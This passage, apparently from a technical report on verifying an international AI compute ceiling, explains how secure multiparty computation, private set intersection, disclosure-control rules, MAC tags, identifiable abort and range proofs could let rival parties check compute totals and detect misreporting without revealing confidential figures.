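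The servers could also check the ceiling every month. Karimi and colleagues built a system in which the servers keep a hidden running record in shares, update it with each new report and release only a flag when the record breaks a rule. For a compute ceiling, the record would be the total since January. The servers add the figures as ordinary shares, then convert them into shares of binary digits to compare them. Karimi and colleagues tested the system on four tasks, including access control and blood-sugar monitoring, and most took well under a second per update. They say that earlier systems often took tens of minutes even for simple rules, partly because those systems used heavier cryptography. The faster system requires the servers to be semi-honest and the majority not to collude.

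### Declared operations against electricity

A threshold check cannot detect a false report, such as A reporting 250 when the true figure is 310. Flagging an anomaly requires a second number to compare with the reported one, preferably from somebody other than A.

A's electricity supplier could provide one. On the round numbers used earlier, 310 units of training take about 300 gigawatt-hours, or roughly one unit per gigawatt-hour. Suppose the parties agree that the ratio should lie between 0.9 and 1.2. The servers can check this without dividing hidden numbers by testing whether the declared operations are at least 0.9 times the electricity and at most 1.2 times, with both sides scaled by ten to avoid fractions. For A's false report of 250 units, 10 × 250 − 9 × 300 is −200, so the lower limit is not met and the servers flag the report. The test takes two comparisons and no multiplication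 of hidden numbers, because the limits are public. If the limits were also confidential, say because they depended on which chips A owns, each would need a triple.

A wider band lets A hide more. With a lower limit of 0.8, A could report as little as 240, so its 250 would pass. But a narrow band would also flag honest companies. A company that replaces old chips with new ones gets more operations from the same electricity. One that serves more customers uses more electricity without doing more training, and the supplier's meter cannot separate training from other uses.

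Chip-hours from a cloud provider's bill are closer to what the parties want to know, but they leave A a good excuse. The round numbers assumed that software uses 40 per cent of a chip's peak speed. If A reports 250 units for the same 215 million chip-hours, it is in effect claiming about 32 per cent, which is mediocre but quite believable. Neither test is much use against a party that understates its compute by a fifth and has prepared an explanation. Both would catch a party that reports half. (They also depend on meters and bills being right.)

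The parties learn different things from the flag. A already knows both numbers, or nearly, so it learns only that others are now suspicious. The other four parties learn that A's ratio lies outside the band, but not how far or in which direction, provided the servers combine the two comparisons into one answer. The supplier learns more when there is no flag. It knows that A used 300 gigawatt-hours, so it can infer that A declared between 270 and 360 units. The supplier could have guessed this from its meter, but the test confirms it, and a narrower band gives a better estimate. The parties may therefore prefer to withhold the result from whoever supplied the comparison figure.

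### Exports against imports

Two states that trade in AI chips should hold matching records. If A recorded exports of 12,000 chips to C last quarter and C recorded imports of 9,500, somebody has made a mistake or is hiding something. The servers can compute the difference from shares and flag it if it exceeds an agreed tolerance, say 500 chips, which again takes two comparisons. Five states form 20 exporter-importer pairs, so with ten chip models there are 200 pairs of figures to check. That takes 400 comparisons, far fewer than in the batches in the table above.

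Innocent mismatches are common in trade records. The UN guide gives the example of goods that pass through one country on their way to another, which the two sides may record differently. It adds that disparities remain even after allowing for this. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January would also cause a mismatch.

If the test raises a flag, A learns that C recorded fewer than 11,500 chips or more than 12,500, and C learns the equivalent about A. The other states learn that A and C disagree or, if the servers combine the flags, only that some pair does. Nobody learns which record is wrong. The test would also miss chips that A sold openly to C and C then smuggled elsewhere, because A's exports would match C's imports.

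### Chips counted twice, or by nobody

Matching individual chips is more precise than matching totals. Suppose every owner lists the serial numbers of its chips, and the chip maker lists those of the chips it has sold. If a number appears on two owners' lists, both have counted the same chip, as could happen when a cloud provider and its customer both report rented machines. No owner has counted a chip whose number appears only on the maker's list.

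Private set intersection finds the entries that lists have in common while hiding the rest. Replacing each serial number with a scrambled code, or hash, is not enough, because serial numbers follow a pattern and a rival could hash all the possible ones. A common method adds secret keys:

1. Each party turns every serial number on its list into a large number h and raises h to a secret power, modulo a large prime.
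2. The parties pass the lists round. Every other party raises each entry to its own secret power and shuffles the list.
3. When all the parties have treated all the lists, they compare them.

Since (hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ, the order of the powers makes no difference, and the same chip gets the same code on every list. Because of the shuffling and the other parties' secret powers, no single party can trace a code back to a chip, but anyone can count the codes that match. If the maker has sold 50,000 chips and 48,700 of their codes appear on at least one owner's list, the other 1,300 chips are missing from the lists and may be in a secret data centre, in a warehouse, or broken.

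The length of each list would reveal how many chips its owner has, which is one of the figures the parties wanted to hide. They can fix this by padding every list with made-up entries to an agreed length. A party could also enter serial numbers that it suspects a rival holds, and a match would confirm the guess. To prevent that, each owner would have to prove that it has the chips on its list.

Two government projects in the UN guide combined this kind of matching with statistics. The US Department of Education linked real student-aid records held by two of its units, without either unit seeing the other's, and computed average loans and grants for 30 categories of student. The averages were close to those from the ordinary method. The guide calls the computing time and network traffic reasonable but gives no figures. Italy's statistical office, Istat, and the Bank of Italy linked synthetic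 records by tax code and used a third organisation to answer queries about the matched records. They found that it could not always protect privacy, because it did not check the number or type of queries they sent.

### The UN's trial on trade records

Official statisticians have already used both techniques to try to find mismatches between countries' records. The UN PET Lab, a group that tests privacy-enhancing technologies for statistical offices, opened in January 2022. Its first project, on international trade, had begun the previous summer, according to The Economist's *The UN is testing technology that processes data confidentially*.

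Accounts differ on who took part. The UK government's summary names the statistical offices of the UK, the Netherlands, Italy and Canada, and so does Istat's own notice. In xD's *UN Global Expo Highlights UN Privacy-Enhancing Technology Lab Participation* (2022), a technology group at the US Census Bureau announces the Bureau's part in the pilot alongside the Netherlands, Italy and the UK, and leaves out Canada. The UN guide settles the question by naming all five: Canada, the United States, the UK, the Netherlands and Italy. The Economist lists the same five. (A Swiss official is among the authors of de Fondeville, Jug and colleagues (2022), *Enabling International Collaboration via UN PET Lab*, but the UN does not list Switzerland as a participant in the trade project.)

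The five offices used figures that the UN already publishes in its Comtrade database, on goods such as wood pulp and clocks. The maize exports to Canada that the United States records should match the maize imports that Canada records from the United States, and the project aimed to find pairs of figures that disagree. Statistical offices blur or withhold details before publication, so the published figures are too coarse to show where and why many of the disagreements arise. The offices hoped eventually to compare the detailed records, which de Fondeville and colleagues note may contain data about individual companies. Starting with public data meant a failure would do no harm. The design did not assume the participants trusted each other.

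The offices tried two systems. In the first, from OpenMined, each office kept its data on its own server, and the servers used MPC to calculate the total value of goods traded across all participants. No office had to disclose how much of any particular good it had traded, and no official had to approve each query. In the second, from the company Oblivious, the offices checked what program an enclave was running before sending it their encrypted data. The program joined the records and computed aggregates, and the enclave produced a signed PDF report that readers could check for later changes. Both systems added random noise to the results to protect individual records.

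This trial is weak evidence about anomaly flags because it did not measure how well either technique finds a false record. According to the guide, the MPC system computed totals, which need only addition, while the enclave joined the records. The guide does not give the number of mismatches, running times or error rates. Its main findings are about convenience. OpenMined's system was easier to use for new questions once the offices had set it up, but it could answer only certain types. The enclave could run any program, but the offices had to approve that program first. The trial did show that five statistical offices could agree on such an arrangement and get it working on public data.

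A follow-up has moved slowly. The US Census Bureau, Statistics Canada and Istat set out to join their data in three phases, using first public, then synthetic and finally private data. In *A New Model for International, Privacy-Preserving Data Science* (Mitchell, 2024), a Census Bureau official reports that the first phase ended with two demonstrations, between Italy and Canada in February 2024 and between the United States and Canada in May. OpenMined's *Bridging Borders, Protecting Privacy* adds that the only result released from the American-Canadian join was the number of matching records, 813. Mitchell says the data was open trade data, whereas OpenMined describes records with names, dates of birth and addresses. Neither says the offices used confidential data. The safeguards OpenMined describes also rely mostly on officials, who review each program before it runs and each result before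 it is released.

Mitchell considers such tools promising but often still in "pre-production development". In the UN's *Report of the Committee of Experts on Big Data and Data Science* (2024), the task team on these technologies still lists private set intersection for trade mismatches as research in progress and says statistical offices face high barriers to adopting the technologies.

### When most flags are false

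Suppose an agreement covers 200 data centres and exactly one sends a false report. The anomaly test flags 90 per cent of false reports and only 5 per cent of honest ones. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured such rates for compute reports.

On average the test raises about 11 flags, 0.9 from the false report and 9.95 from the 199 honest ones. The chance that any particular flag is real is 0.9 / 10.85, or about one in twelve. If the parties respond to each flag by sending inspectors or opening the books, they will expose the confidential figures of about ten honest sites to find one cheat. Testing every quarter would produce about 40 false alarms a year.

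Merging all the flags into one answer, "somebody's report looks wrong", would protect the honest sites, but it would be useless here because the merged flag would almost always be raised. The chance that 199 honest sites all pass is 0.95¹⁹⁹, or about one in 27,000. Even with five honest parties, the flag would be raised 23 per cent of the time.

The servers could instead count the flags and reveal only whether there are more than, say, 20. Honest sites would produce about ten, give or take three, so a count above 20 would be strong evidence that something is wrong. This test would detect widespread misreporting, since the count would rise to about 35 if 30 of the 200 sites lied. But it would miss a single liar, who would add less than one flag on average.

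Adding a second test is a better way to find the individual site. If the servers check electricity and then chip-hours, and name only the sites that fail both, the 199 honest sites produce about 0.5 flags (199 × 0.05 × 0.05), and the false report is caught 81 per cent of the time. About three flags in five are real. The servers can keep the result of the first test hidden, so a site that fails only one test never comes under suspicion. These figures assume that the errors of the two tests are unrelated, which is optimistic. An honest company that has just installed a new type of chip could fail both for the same reason. A dishonest company that knows both bands can also report false figures that fall within them.

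## What the published answer gives away

Even a flawless protocol reveals whatever can be inferred from its answer. Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022) point out in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* that the usual definition of security does not limit how much that can be. A protocol that published all five parties' figures would count as secure if they had agreed on that output.

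The parties cannot eliminate this leakage, because an output that carried no information about the inputs would be useless, as Ricciato, Bujnowska and colleagues at Eurostat point out in *A reflection on privacy and data confidentiality in Official Statistics*. But the parties can choose which answers to release and how often, and this choice matters most when the contributors are few and very unequal.

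### What 700 tells each party

Anyone who knows some of the figures can subtract them from the total.

| Who pools their figures | Subtracted from 700 | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 310 | B, C, D and E used 390 |
| B alone | 240 | A, C, D and E used 460 |
| A and B | 550 | C, D and E used 150 |
| B, C and D | 375 | A and E used 325 |
| A, B, C and D | 685 | E used exactly 15 |

Each remainder is also an upper limit on every figure it includes. B, C and D can't separate A's figure from E's, but they know that A used at most 325, which is within 5 per cent of A's actual figure because E is so small. A cloud provider that rents machines to all three would know roughly what they used and could do the subtraction even if they didn't conspire.

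Baccarini and colleagues measured this kind of leakage for average salaries, prompted by studies of the gender pay gap in Boston. They found that the attacker's own figure makes no difference, because the attacker can subtract it. The target is better protected when there are more "spectators", meaning contributors who are neither attackers nor targets. With five spectators, an attacker's uncertainty about one person's salary falls by less than 5 per cent, and limiting the fall to 1 per cent takes 24. When A tries to work out B's figure, there are only three spectators. The percentages are also averages over many possible sets of salaries, so they are a poor guide for a party like A, which accounts for 44 per cent of the total.

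### When somebody leaves

If E withdraws and the other four rerun the sum with the same figures, the total drops from 700 to 685, which reveals E's 15. Totals with and without D would reveal D's 40 in the same way. E took no part in the second run and could have prevented this only by staying. Baccarini and colleagues prove that the same holds for any participant who leaves while nothing else changes.

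The proposed remedy is to change many participants at once. Leakage is lowest when about half the spectators stay and new ones replace the rest. A second run then reveals about a third as much about each participant as the first did. This works for a city's many employers, but there are too few major holders of AI compute to rotate them this way.

E's figure will be harder to infer from next year's total, because the drop will combine E's departure with the other four parties' growth. Late changes within one reporting period are more dangerous. If B corrects its 240 to 250 and the published total rises from 700 to 710, anyone who knows that B filed the correction can work out its size. The parties can avoid this by holding corrections until the next scheduled total.

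### Ten questions find the total

A threshold check reveals less than the total, but repeating it with different limits can reveal the total itself. Suppose the total is a whole number from 0 to 1,023 and someone may ask whether it is above any limit they choose. They start in the middle and learn that it is above 511. They then learn that it is not above 767, is above 639 and is not above 703, so after four questions they know it lies between 640 and 703. Each further question halves the range, and after the tenth only 700 is left.

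Fixing the limit at 650 does not prevent this, because A can vary its own entry instead. If A enters 260, the servers add the others' 390, get exactly 650 and answer no. If A enters 261, they answer yes. Each entry tests the others' total against a different value, so about ten runs with well-chosen false entries are enough for A to find the 390. False entries would gain A nothing if the servers published a sum, because A would just subtract its own entry again.

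*McFIL* (Zinkus, Cao and Green, 2023) presents software that finds such attacks automatically. The software needs only a description of the function that the parties want to compute, and it looks for the inputs that eliminate the most possibilities at each run. On Yao's millionaires' problem it rediscovered this halving search, which finds a 32-bit number in 32 runs without breaking the protocol's security guarantee in any of them.

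Repeating the check honestly also leaks information, though more slowly. Suppose the servers check the running total every month, and it first passes 650 in December. If the parties used compute at a steady pace, the total at the end of November was eleven twelfths of the annual total. It was also no more than 650, so the annual total was at most 709. A single check in December would have revealed only that the annual total was above 650.

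### The rules statistical offices use

Statistical offices have dealt with this problem for decades, because a table of turnover by region and industry often has cells that cover only a few companies. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard rules.

The simplest rule is a minimum number of contributors, normally three, because with only two, each can always work out the other's figures. If an office thinks three contributors might pool their data, it needs a minimum of five, which the five-party total just meets.

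A minimum number takes no account of size, so many offices add the p% rule. Call the total X, the largest contribution x₁ and the second largest x₂. The office withholds the total if

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) · x₁.

The reasoning is that the second-largest contributor can make the closest estimate of the largest. It subtracts its own figure from the total and gets a number that is too high by exactly what the smaller contributors added. The rule requires this error to be at least p per cent of x₁. With p = 10:

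| Total of | X | Left after the two largest | 10% of the largest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D and E | 700 | 150 | 31 | release |
| A, B and E | 565 | 15 | 31 | withhold |

Some offices instead withhold a total only when one contributor accounts for more than, say, 90 per cent of it. A contributes 55 per cent of the 565, so this rule would release the total, and B could then work out that A's figure is at most 325. Hundepool and colleagues consider the rule inadequate for this reason.

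The p% rule has stricter versions, and rival states would probably want them. One version assumes that several contributors pool their figures. If B and C pool theirs, their estimate of A is still 55 too high because it includes D's and E's figures, and the five-party total passes. If D joins them, the estimate is too high by only E's 15, and the total fails.

Another version of the rule allows for what rivals already know. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, the online edition of the handbook's chapter on such tables, describes a rule for cases where the second-largest contributor can estimate the smaller ones' combined figure to within q per cent. The office then withholds the total if that combined figure is less than p/q times the largest contribution. If B can estimate the 150 to within 20 per cent, it can estimate A to within 30 units, which is just under 10 per cent of 310. The limit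 becomes 155, so the office withholds the five-party total because 150 is too low. Outsiders already publish estimates of AI companies' compute spending, so this assumption seems more realistic than assuming that rivals know nothing.

Offices also have to count linked contributors as one. sdcTools gives the example of a company whose branches report separately. For compute, the link could be political. If B, C and D all answer to one government, they count as a single contributor of 375, and only E's 15 then hides A's 310.

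### Writing the rules into the protocol

A statistical office applies these rules to data that its staff can read. In MPC the servers have to apply the p% rule to hidden numbers before they release anything. They don't need to know who is largest. For every ordered pair of parties i and j, they can test whether

10X − 10xⱼ − 11xᵢ ≥ 0,

which is the p% rule for p = 10 with i as the largest and j as the second largest. If all the tests succeed, the real top two must have passed. Five parties make 20 ordered pairs, so this takes 20 comparisons of the sort that the servers already use for threshold checks. They multiply the hidden results into one answer and release the total only if it is yes.

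However, Hundepool and colleagues insist that an office keep the value of p secret, which is difficult when every party has to approve the program. If B knows that the total passed with p = 10, it knows that the smaller parties add at least a tenth of A's figure. B can then lower its upper limit on A's figure from 460 to 418 by dividing by 1.1. A refusal also reveals information. If the servers withhold the total of A, B and E, then A, which knows p and its own 310, learns that E used less than 31. The parties could set p higher than they need to allow for this.

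The p% rule also applies to one total at a time, so combinations of totals need separate rules. If the five parties have published a total of 700, a subtotal for any three of them reveals the sum of the other two, and each of those two can subtract its own figure to find the other's. A subtotal for four reveals the fifth party's figure to everyone, and a subtotal for one or two breaks the minimum of three. So once five parties have published a total, no subtotal of the same figures is safe.

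One way to control combinations is to check each new question against all previous answers. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) explains that this is hard if users may write their own questions, because two differently worded questions can have the same meaning, and in a rich enough query language no program can always detect that. A short, fixed list of permitted questions avoids the problem. The parties could agree in advance that each year the servers will run one threshold check, at 650, and compute one total.

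The usage-measurement system that Geoghegan and Jones describe is based on the Distributed Aggregation Protocol, which already has several such limits. In the version from the internet standards body, IETF (2025), the servers do not release a total below a minimum number of reports. Each report can count towards only one batch, and the servers release each batch's total only once. They also reject reports that arrive after the release, because comparing the old total with a new one would expose the late reports. Nobody can change the settings of a measurement task once it exists. The protocol is not yet a finished standard. Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues (2026) issued draft 20 of *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* in October.

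These limits suit a compute agreement well, but the protocol relies on many contributors, and some could be fake. An attacker could meet the minimum batch size by submitting all but one of the reports itself, then subtract its own from the total to learn the one honest report. This is easier to prevent in a treaty with five named parties, as long as nobody can register a shell company as a sixth.

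By contrast, *Towards a Shared Infrastructure for Multi-Party Secure Private Computing in the ESS* (Ricciato, 2024) lists output privacy as outside the scope of Eurostat's JOCONDE project. That is defensible when a statistical office receives the result, since Ricciato and colleagues think legal duties and non-disclosure agreements can restrain such a recipient. The defence is weaker for a compute agreement, where the rivals themselves receive the result.

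### Who may add a question

A list is only as good as the procedure for changing it, which Bluemke and colleagues call flow governance. They compare it to a safe-deposit box that opens only with several keys, and suggest MPC as a way to enforce the arrangement by cryptography as well as by law. How many keys there are depends on the servers. If each of the five parties runs one and all five must take part, any of them can block a new question by refusing to load the program. If three outside institutes run the servers, the institutes can together compute anything they like from the shares, whatever the treaty requires. (With enclaves, the parties would approve the program's code instead.)

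Deleting the shares after each run would stop anyone from asking new questions about old data. Ricciato describes this as part of JOCONDE's design, which keeps only the audit logs. However, if the parties later began to suspect one member, they couldn't go back to last year's figures unless everyone submitted those figures again.

Ah-Fat and Huth (2020), in *Two and Three-Party Digital Goods Auctions*, argue that participants should be able to gauge the leakage for themselves before they join. Before approving a question, the parties could run it through a tool like *McFIL*. If the tool found serious leakage, that would be a good reason to reject the question, but finding little is weaker evidence that the question is safe, because the software searches one step at a time and relies on approximations.

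### What the rules cost

Requiring unanimous approval lets A block the question "is A above 300?", but also any question that might expose its cheating. Majority approval would remove this veto, but four parties could then approve questions aimed at the fifth. A partial solution is to agree on the follow-up questions in advance, before anyone knows whom they will hurt. For instance, the parties might agree that if the total is above 650, the servers will also check whether it is above 750. Each such check reveals a little more, but only when the total has exceeded the previous threshold.

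Limiting how often the parties can repeat the check delays the answer. With one check a year, they might find out in December that they passed the ceiling in March. With monthly checks, they would find out within weeks, but the results would also reveal roughly how fast total compute is growing. That disclosure seems worth accepting for a ceiling meant to slow AI development.

A more serious drawback of the p% rule is that it withholds totals when one party dominates. Suppose A grows to 1,600 units while the others stay where they are. The parties other than A and B still add up to 150, which is now less than 10 per cent of A's figure, so the servers withhold the total just when the others most need to see it. Official statisticians have met a milder form of this problem. According to sdcTools, the standard rules would have blanked out a very large part of the detailed foreign trade tables,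 so for those tables statistical offices protect only companies that ask for it. That solution would not work for a compute ceiling, because every party would ask for protection.

Consent is another way out. In the UK, according to the Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys*, a business table that would disclose one company's information needs that company's written agreement. But one consent may not be enough. For the total of A, B and E, A's consent would leave B exposed to A, so both would have to agree. (Random noise, as in differential privacy, is a further remedy, but enough noise to hide A's 310 would make a total of 700 nearly useless.)

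The threshold check is the better fallback. With A at 1,600, the servers can withhold the total of 1,990 and still report that it is above 650. B then learns that the other four used more than 410, which doesn't reveal how far ahead A is, and everyone learns that the total has exceeded the ceiling. Cautious parties could therefore agree to make the scheduled threshold check the main output and release the total only in years when it passes the p% rule. But parties who know the rule could still infer from a missing total that somebody has become dominant, and they could probably guess who.

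## Participants who break the protocol

Release rules only help if the servers apply them, and in the simple sum nobody can tell whether they did. In the earlier example, the three servers held sub-totals of 520, 626 and 563, which wrap to a total of 700. Suppose server 3's operator secretly works for A and waits until the other two servers have published. The operator adds 563 to their numbers and learns that the total is 700. To bring the announced total down to 645, just under the ceiling, the operator publishes 508, which looks as random as the true number.

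### Tags under a key that nobody holds

The usual defence comes from SPDZ, a protocol that Damgård, Pastro and colleagues introduced in *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption* (2012). SPDZ gives every hidden number x a tag αx, which is also hidden, where α is a random secret key. The servers hold x, αx and α only as additive shares, so nobody knows the key. Since αx + αy = α(x + y), servers that add up five figures can also add their tags to get a tag for the total.

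Suppose α is 358. The tag for 700 is 358 × 700, which wraps to 368, and the servers might hold it as the shares 905, 140 and 332. If server 3 lowers the total to 600, the matching tag would be 892, but the tag shares still add up to 368. To hide the change, server 3 would have to add 524 to its tag share. That number depends on α, and all 1,009 possibilities are equally likely, so a guess has a 1 in 1,009 chance of succeeding. In general the chance is about 1/p, or roughly one in 10¹⁹ for a 64-bit prime.

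The servers need α to check a tag, but anyone who knows α can forge one. The order of the steps solves this:

1. Each server publishes a commitment to its share of the total and its share of the tag, which fixes both numbers without revealing them.
2. The servers reveal their shares of α.
3. They open the commitments and accept the total only if α times the total equals the tag.

The commitments also stop server 3 from choosing its number after seeing the others. In longer calculations the servers publish masked numbers along the way, and they check all of those together at the end. (Later versions test the equation without revealing α, so the servers can keep the same key.)

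The 1/p chance requires p to be prime, but the threshold check described earlier counts modulo 2048. A cheat who adds 1024 to the masked number that the servers publish turns "above 650" into "not above 650". The matching change to the tag is 1024α, which wraps to either 0 or 1024, so a guess succeeds half the time. *SoK*, a survey of MPC protocols (De Viti, Anand and colleagues, 2025), describes the remedy, which is for the servers to lengthen all their numbers by s binary digits. This cuts the chance of a successful guess to at most 1 in 2ˢ.

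### Preparation and its price

A tag proves that a number has not changed since the servers tagged it, but the number may have been wrong from the start. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) points out that a valid tag does not make a multiplication triple correct. If a triple (a, b, c) has c = ab + 1 instead of c = ab, every product made with it is off by one and still carries a valid tag.

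The servers therefore test each triple by "sacrificing" another, (a′, b′, c′). They draw a random number t, publish ρ = ta − a′ and σ = b − b′, and compute

tc − c′ − σa′ − ρb′ − σρ.

The result is zero if both triples are correct. If c is wrong by Δ and c′ by Δ′, the result is tΔ − Δ′. The servers draw t only after the triples exist, so a cheater can make the two errors cancel only by luck. The servers then discard the second triple, because the published numbers link it to the first.

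Input parties also need prepared numbers. The servers reveal a tagged random number, say 850, to A alone. A publishes 310 − 850, which wraps to 469, and the servers add 469 to the hidden 850. They now hold A's 310 with a valid tag, even though A never knew the key.

The servers can prepare all this before any figures exist. Damgård and colleagues use an encryption scheme that allows one multiplication of encrypted numbers, and each server must prove that its ciphertexts are well formed. With three servers, preparing one 64-bit multiplication took about 13 milliseconds, and performing it took 0.05 milliseconds. The method makes several hundred thousand triples at once, so at that rate the smallest batch would have taken nearly two hours on 2012 machines, though a plain total needs no triples.

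According to *Collaborative CP-NIZKs* (2024), tags double the time each operation takes, because the servers update both the number and its tag. The total overhead depends mostly on whether the protocol can assume an honest majority. Keller (2020) used *MP-SPDZ*, a software package that runs the same program under many protocols, to time a task that a compute agreement could plausibly need. The servers multiplied two hidden lists of 100,000 numbers, entry by entry, and added up the products. If one list held chip counts and the other held confidential conversion ratios, the result would be a total in common units.

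| Servers assumed to be | Honest majority? | One machine | Simulated long distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| semi-honest | yes | 0.08 s | 1.8 s |
| malicious | yes | 0.4 s | 14 s |
| semi-honest | no | 0.9 s | 29 s |
| malicious | no | 67 s | 170 s |

With an honest majority, protection against malicious servers makes the task five to eight times slower. Without an honest majority, it makes the task six to 74 times slower, although the last two rows use different techniques to prepare triples, so that comparison is rough. On a machine-learning task with over a million multiplications, this protection raised Keller's two-server times from 28 to 973 seconds and the traffic from 8 to 109 gigabytes. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) reports a smaller slowdown for another two-server task, from 183 to 586 seconds. These slowdowns matter to companies that want to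 run neural networks on hidden data, but they hardly matter for a compute agreement that needs only a few calculations a year.

### How many cheats five servers can survive

SPDZ detects a false total but does not recover the true one. Recovering it requires enough honest servers, and researchers worked out how many in the late 1980s.

*Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, 1988) proves that n servers with private connections can compute any function if fewer than n/3 of them are malicious, so five servers can withstand one malicious server. The honest servers always get the right answer, and the malicious ones learn nothing extra. For some functions, no protocol can withstand n/3 malicious servers.

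When five servers add up their Shamir shares of the invented figures, they get 89, 487, 885, 274 and 672, which all lie on a line that crosses the axis at 700. If server 3 publishes 785 instead of 885, the other four numbers still lie on that line, so everyone can read off 700 and see which server was wrong. With only three servers, the published numbers would be 89, 487 and 785. No line passes through all three, but a line passes through any two, so nobody can tell which number is false.

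An input party can also cheat by handing out shares that don't all lie on one line. In one version of the protocol, the servers test for this, and if more than the tolerated number of servers report a fault, they replace the party's figure with a default. Ben-Or and colleagues suggest zero, which would be a bad choice for a compute ceiling because A could send bad shares on purpose and lower the total to 390. The treaty should set the default to the highest figure a party may enter.

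In *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority* (1989), Rabin and Ben-Or raised the limit on dishonest servers to fewer than half, or two out of five. Their method has a negligible chance of error and needs a broadcast channel, which guarantees that everyone receives the same message. With two false shares out of five, the honest servers can no longer pick out the right curve from the shares alone, so each share carries check numbers. Suppose A gives server 1 a share s and a random y, and gives server 2 a random k and m = s + ky. To pass off a false share s′, server 1 needs the one y′ for which s′ + ky′ = m, but it can only guess y′ because it does not know k. In *Efficient Multiparty Computations with Dishonest Minority* (1998), Cramer, Damgård and colleagues found that part of the protocol failed against an attacker who chooses which servers to corrupt during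 the run, and they replaced that part.

Without an honest majority, the parties also lose fairness, the guarantee that either everyone gets the answer or nobody does. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no protocol can guarantee fairness in general if half or more of the parties may be malicious. Messages arrive one after another, so at some point one side knows more than the other and can stop there. In SPDZ, server 3 can wait until the other two have opened their commitments, work out that the total is 700, and refuse to open its own. Goldwasser and Levin describe a method that achieves a weaker kind of fairness even with a faulty majority. It reveals the answer little by little, so a party that stops early is only slightly ahead.

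For five servers, the choice looks like this:

| Method | Malicious servers it withstands | Servers that can jointly read A's figure | Can one server stop the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Or and colleagues | 1 | 2 | no |
| Rabin and Ben-Or | 2 | 3 | no |
| SPDZ | 4 | 5 | yes |

Rival states will probably look first at the third column, which favours SPDZ.

### Naming whoever stopped the run

In a protocol that offers security with abort, the honest parties get either the right answer or none, and the cheaters decide which. All the protocols in Keller's package that protect against malicious servers work this way. In SPDZ, a failed check shows that somebody cheated but not who. Damgård and colleagues say it is possible to identify the cheater, but they do not know how to do so without making the amount of work grow faster with the number of servers.

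Being unable to identify who made a run fail would be a serious weakness in a treaty. If A expects the total to exceed the ceiling, its server can send one false share every year to make the run fail. The treaty body could record only the failure, with five suspects and no evidence against any of them.

Identifiable abort closes this gap. A run can still fail, but the honest parties can then identify at least one cheater. One way to do this is to return to an older design in which each server's share carries a separate tag for every other server. Damgård and colleagues moved away from it because the number of tags grows with the square of the number of servers. Five servers would need about 25 tags for each hidden number, which is no burden for an annual total.

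Tags that only one server can check are poor evidence for outsiders. If D says that B's share failed the check, B can reply that D is lying. For a treaty body to settle the dispute, the servers would have to sign every message and publish commitments to their shares at the start, so that inspectors could repeat the checks. A missing message is harder to judge, because B may insist that it sent the message and D that it never arrived. A shared notice board with deadlines would help, since everyone could see whether B had posted its message in time. Even then, the body would know only whose server had failed, not whether the cause was sabotage, a power cut or a break-in.

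With guaranteed output, the honest parties receive the answer even if others quit, so no one gains by quitting. This requires an honest majority. The simplest reason, given by Keller, is that when one of two parties stops communicating, the other cannot continue. If the parties can rely on an honest majority, the guarantee adds little communication. *SLIDE* (2026), a paper on shuffling hidden lists, cites protocols in which each server sends 5.5 to 7.5 numbers per multiplication with guaranteed output, compared with 5.5 in protocols that allow an abort.

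Rabin and Ben-Or point out a gap in this guarantee. If one of three servers quits, their definition allows the other two to share everything they hold with each other and finish the computation. This is harmless if honest parties have no interest in each other's secrets, but rival states that follow the protocol would still like to see each other's figures. The protocol can close the gap by keeping inputs secret from coalitions one larger than the number of malicious servers. With five servers, this lowers the number of malicious servers that can be tolerated from two to one.

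Identifiable abort, with all five parties running servers, therefore seems the best fit for rivals. Each party's own server still protects its figure, and a party that stops the run is identified and must explain why. The treaty must also set consequences for stopping. If only exceeding the ceiling is penalized, a party that expects the total to exceed it will stop the run. One option is to treat a second unexplained stop as if the total had exceeded the ceiling.

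### Impossible figures and changed figures

An input party can also make the total wrong while following every rule about messages. Suppose E, whose true figure is 15, enters 949, which is equivalent to −60 modulo 1009. The total becomes 625, which is under the ceiling, so the smallest party has cancelled the whole group's excess. The shares don't reveal the false entry, because shares of 949 look as random as any others.

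A range proof prevents this by showing that a hidden figure lies between agreed bounds, such as 0 and 511. Each party enters its figure as nine hidden binary digits, so A enters 310 as 100110110. The servers check that every digit d satisfies d(d − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. They then multiply each digit by its place value and add the results to get the hidden figure, which cannot be 949 because the largest number nine binary digits can represent is 511.

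Checking the digits takes nine multiplications of hidden numbers per party. Prio, a system that Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017, moves most of that work to the input party, which knows its own digits. In simplified form:

1. A finds a polynomial f that passes through its nine digits and a polynomial g that passes through the same digits minus one.
2. A multiplies them to get h, which must be zero at all nine points, and sends shares of h to the servers.
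3. The servers check the zeros, pick a random point r, and test whether f(r) · g(r) = h(r).

The servers can compute shares of all three values by addition, so the test needs only one multiplication. A false h can match the true product at no more than 16 points, so with a 62-bit prime a dishonest proof almost never passes. De Viti and colleagues describe the same kind of test for checking triples in bulk. The two-server system mentioned earlier for collecting usage measurements uses a later version of these proofs. The proofs protect honest servers against bad inputs, but a malicious server could still falsify the sum. A compute agreement would therefore need tags as well.

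The bounds have to fit the largest party, so a small party can enter a value far above its true one. E, for example, could enter anything up to 511. Setting tighter bounds for each party would reveal roughly how large each one is.

Commitments deal with a party that changes its figure between runs. Suppose A sees the total of 700, stops the run before the others see it, and enters 250 when they try again. The new total is 640. To prevent this, every party can publish a commitment to its figure before the first run. In a common scheme, due to Torben Pedersen, the commitment to a figure x is

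C = uˣ · vʳ modulo a large prime,

where u and v are public and r is a secret random number. C reveals nothing about x, however much computing power an attacker has. A could open it as a different figure only by solving a mathematical problem, the discrete logarithm, that is believed to be infeasible for today's computers.

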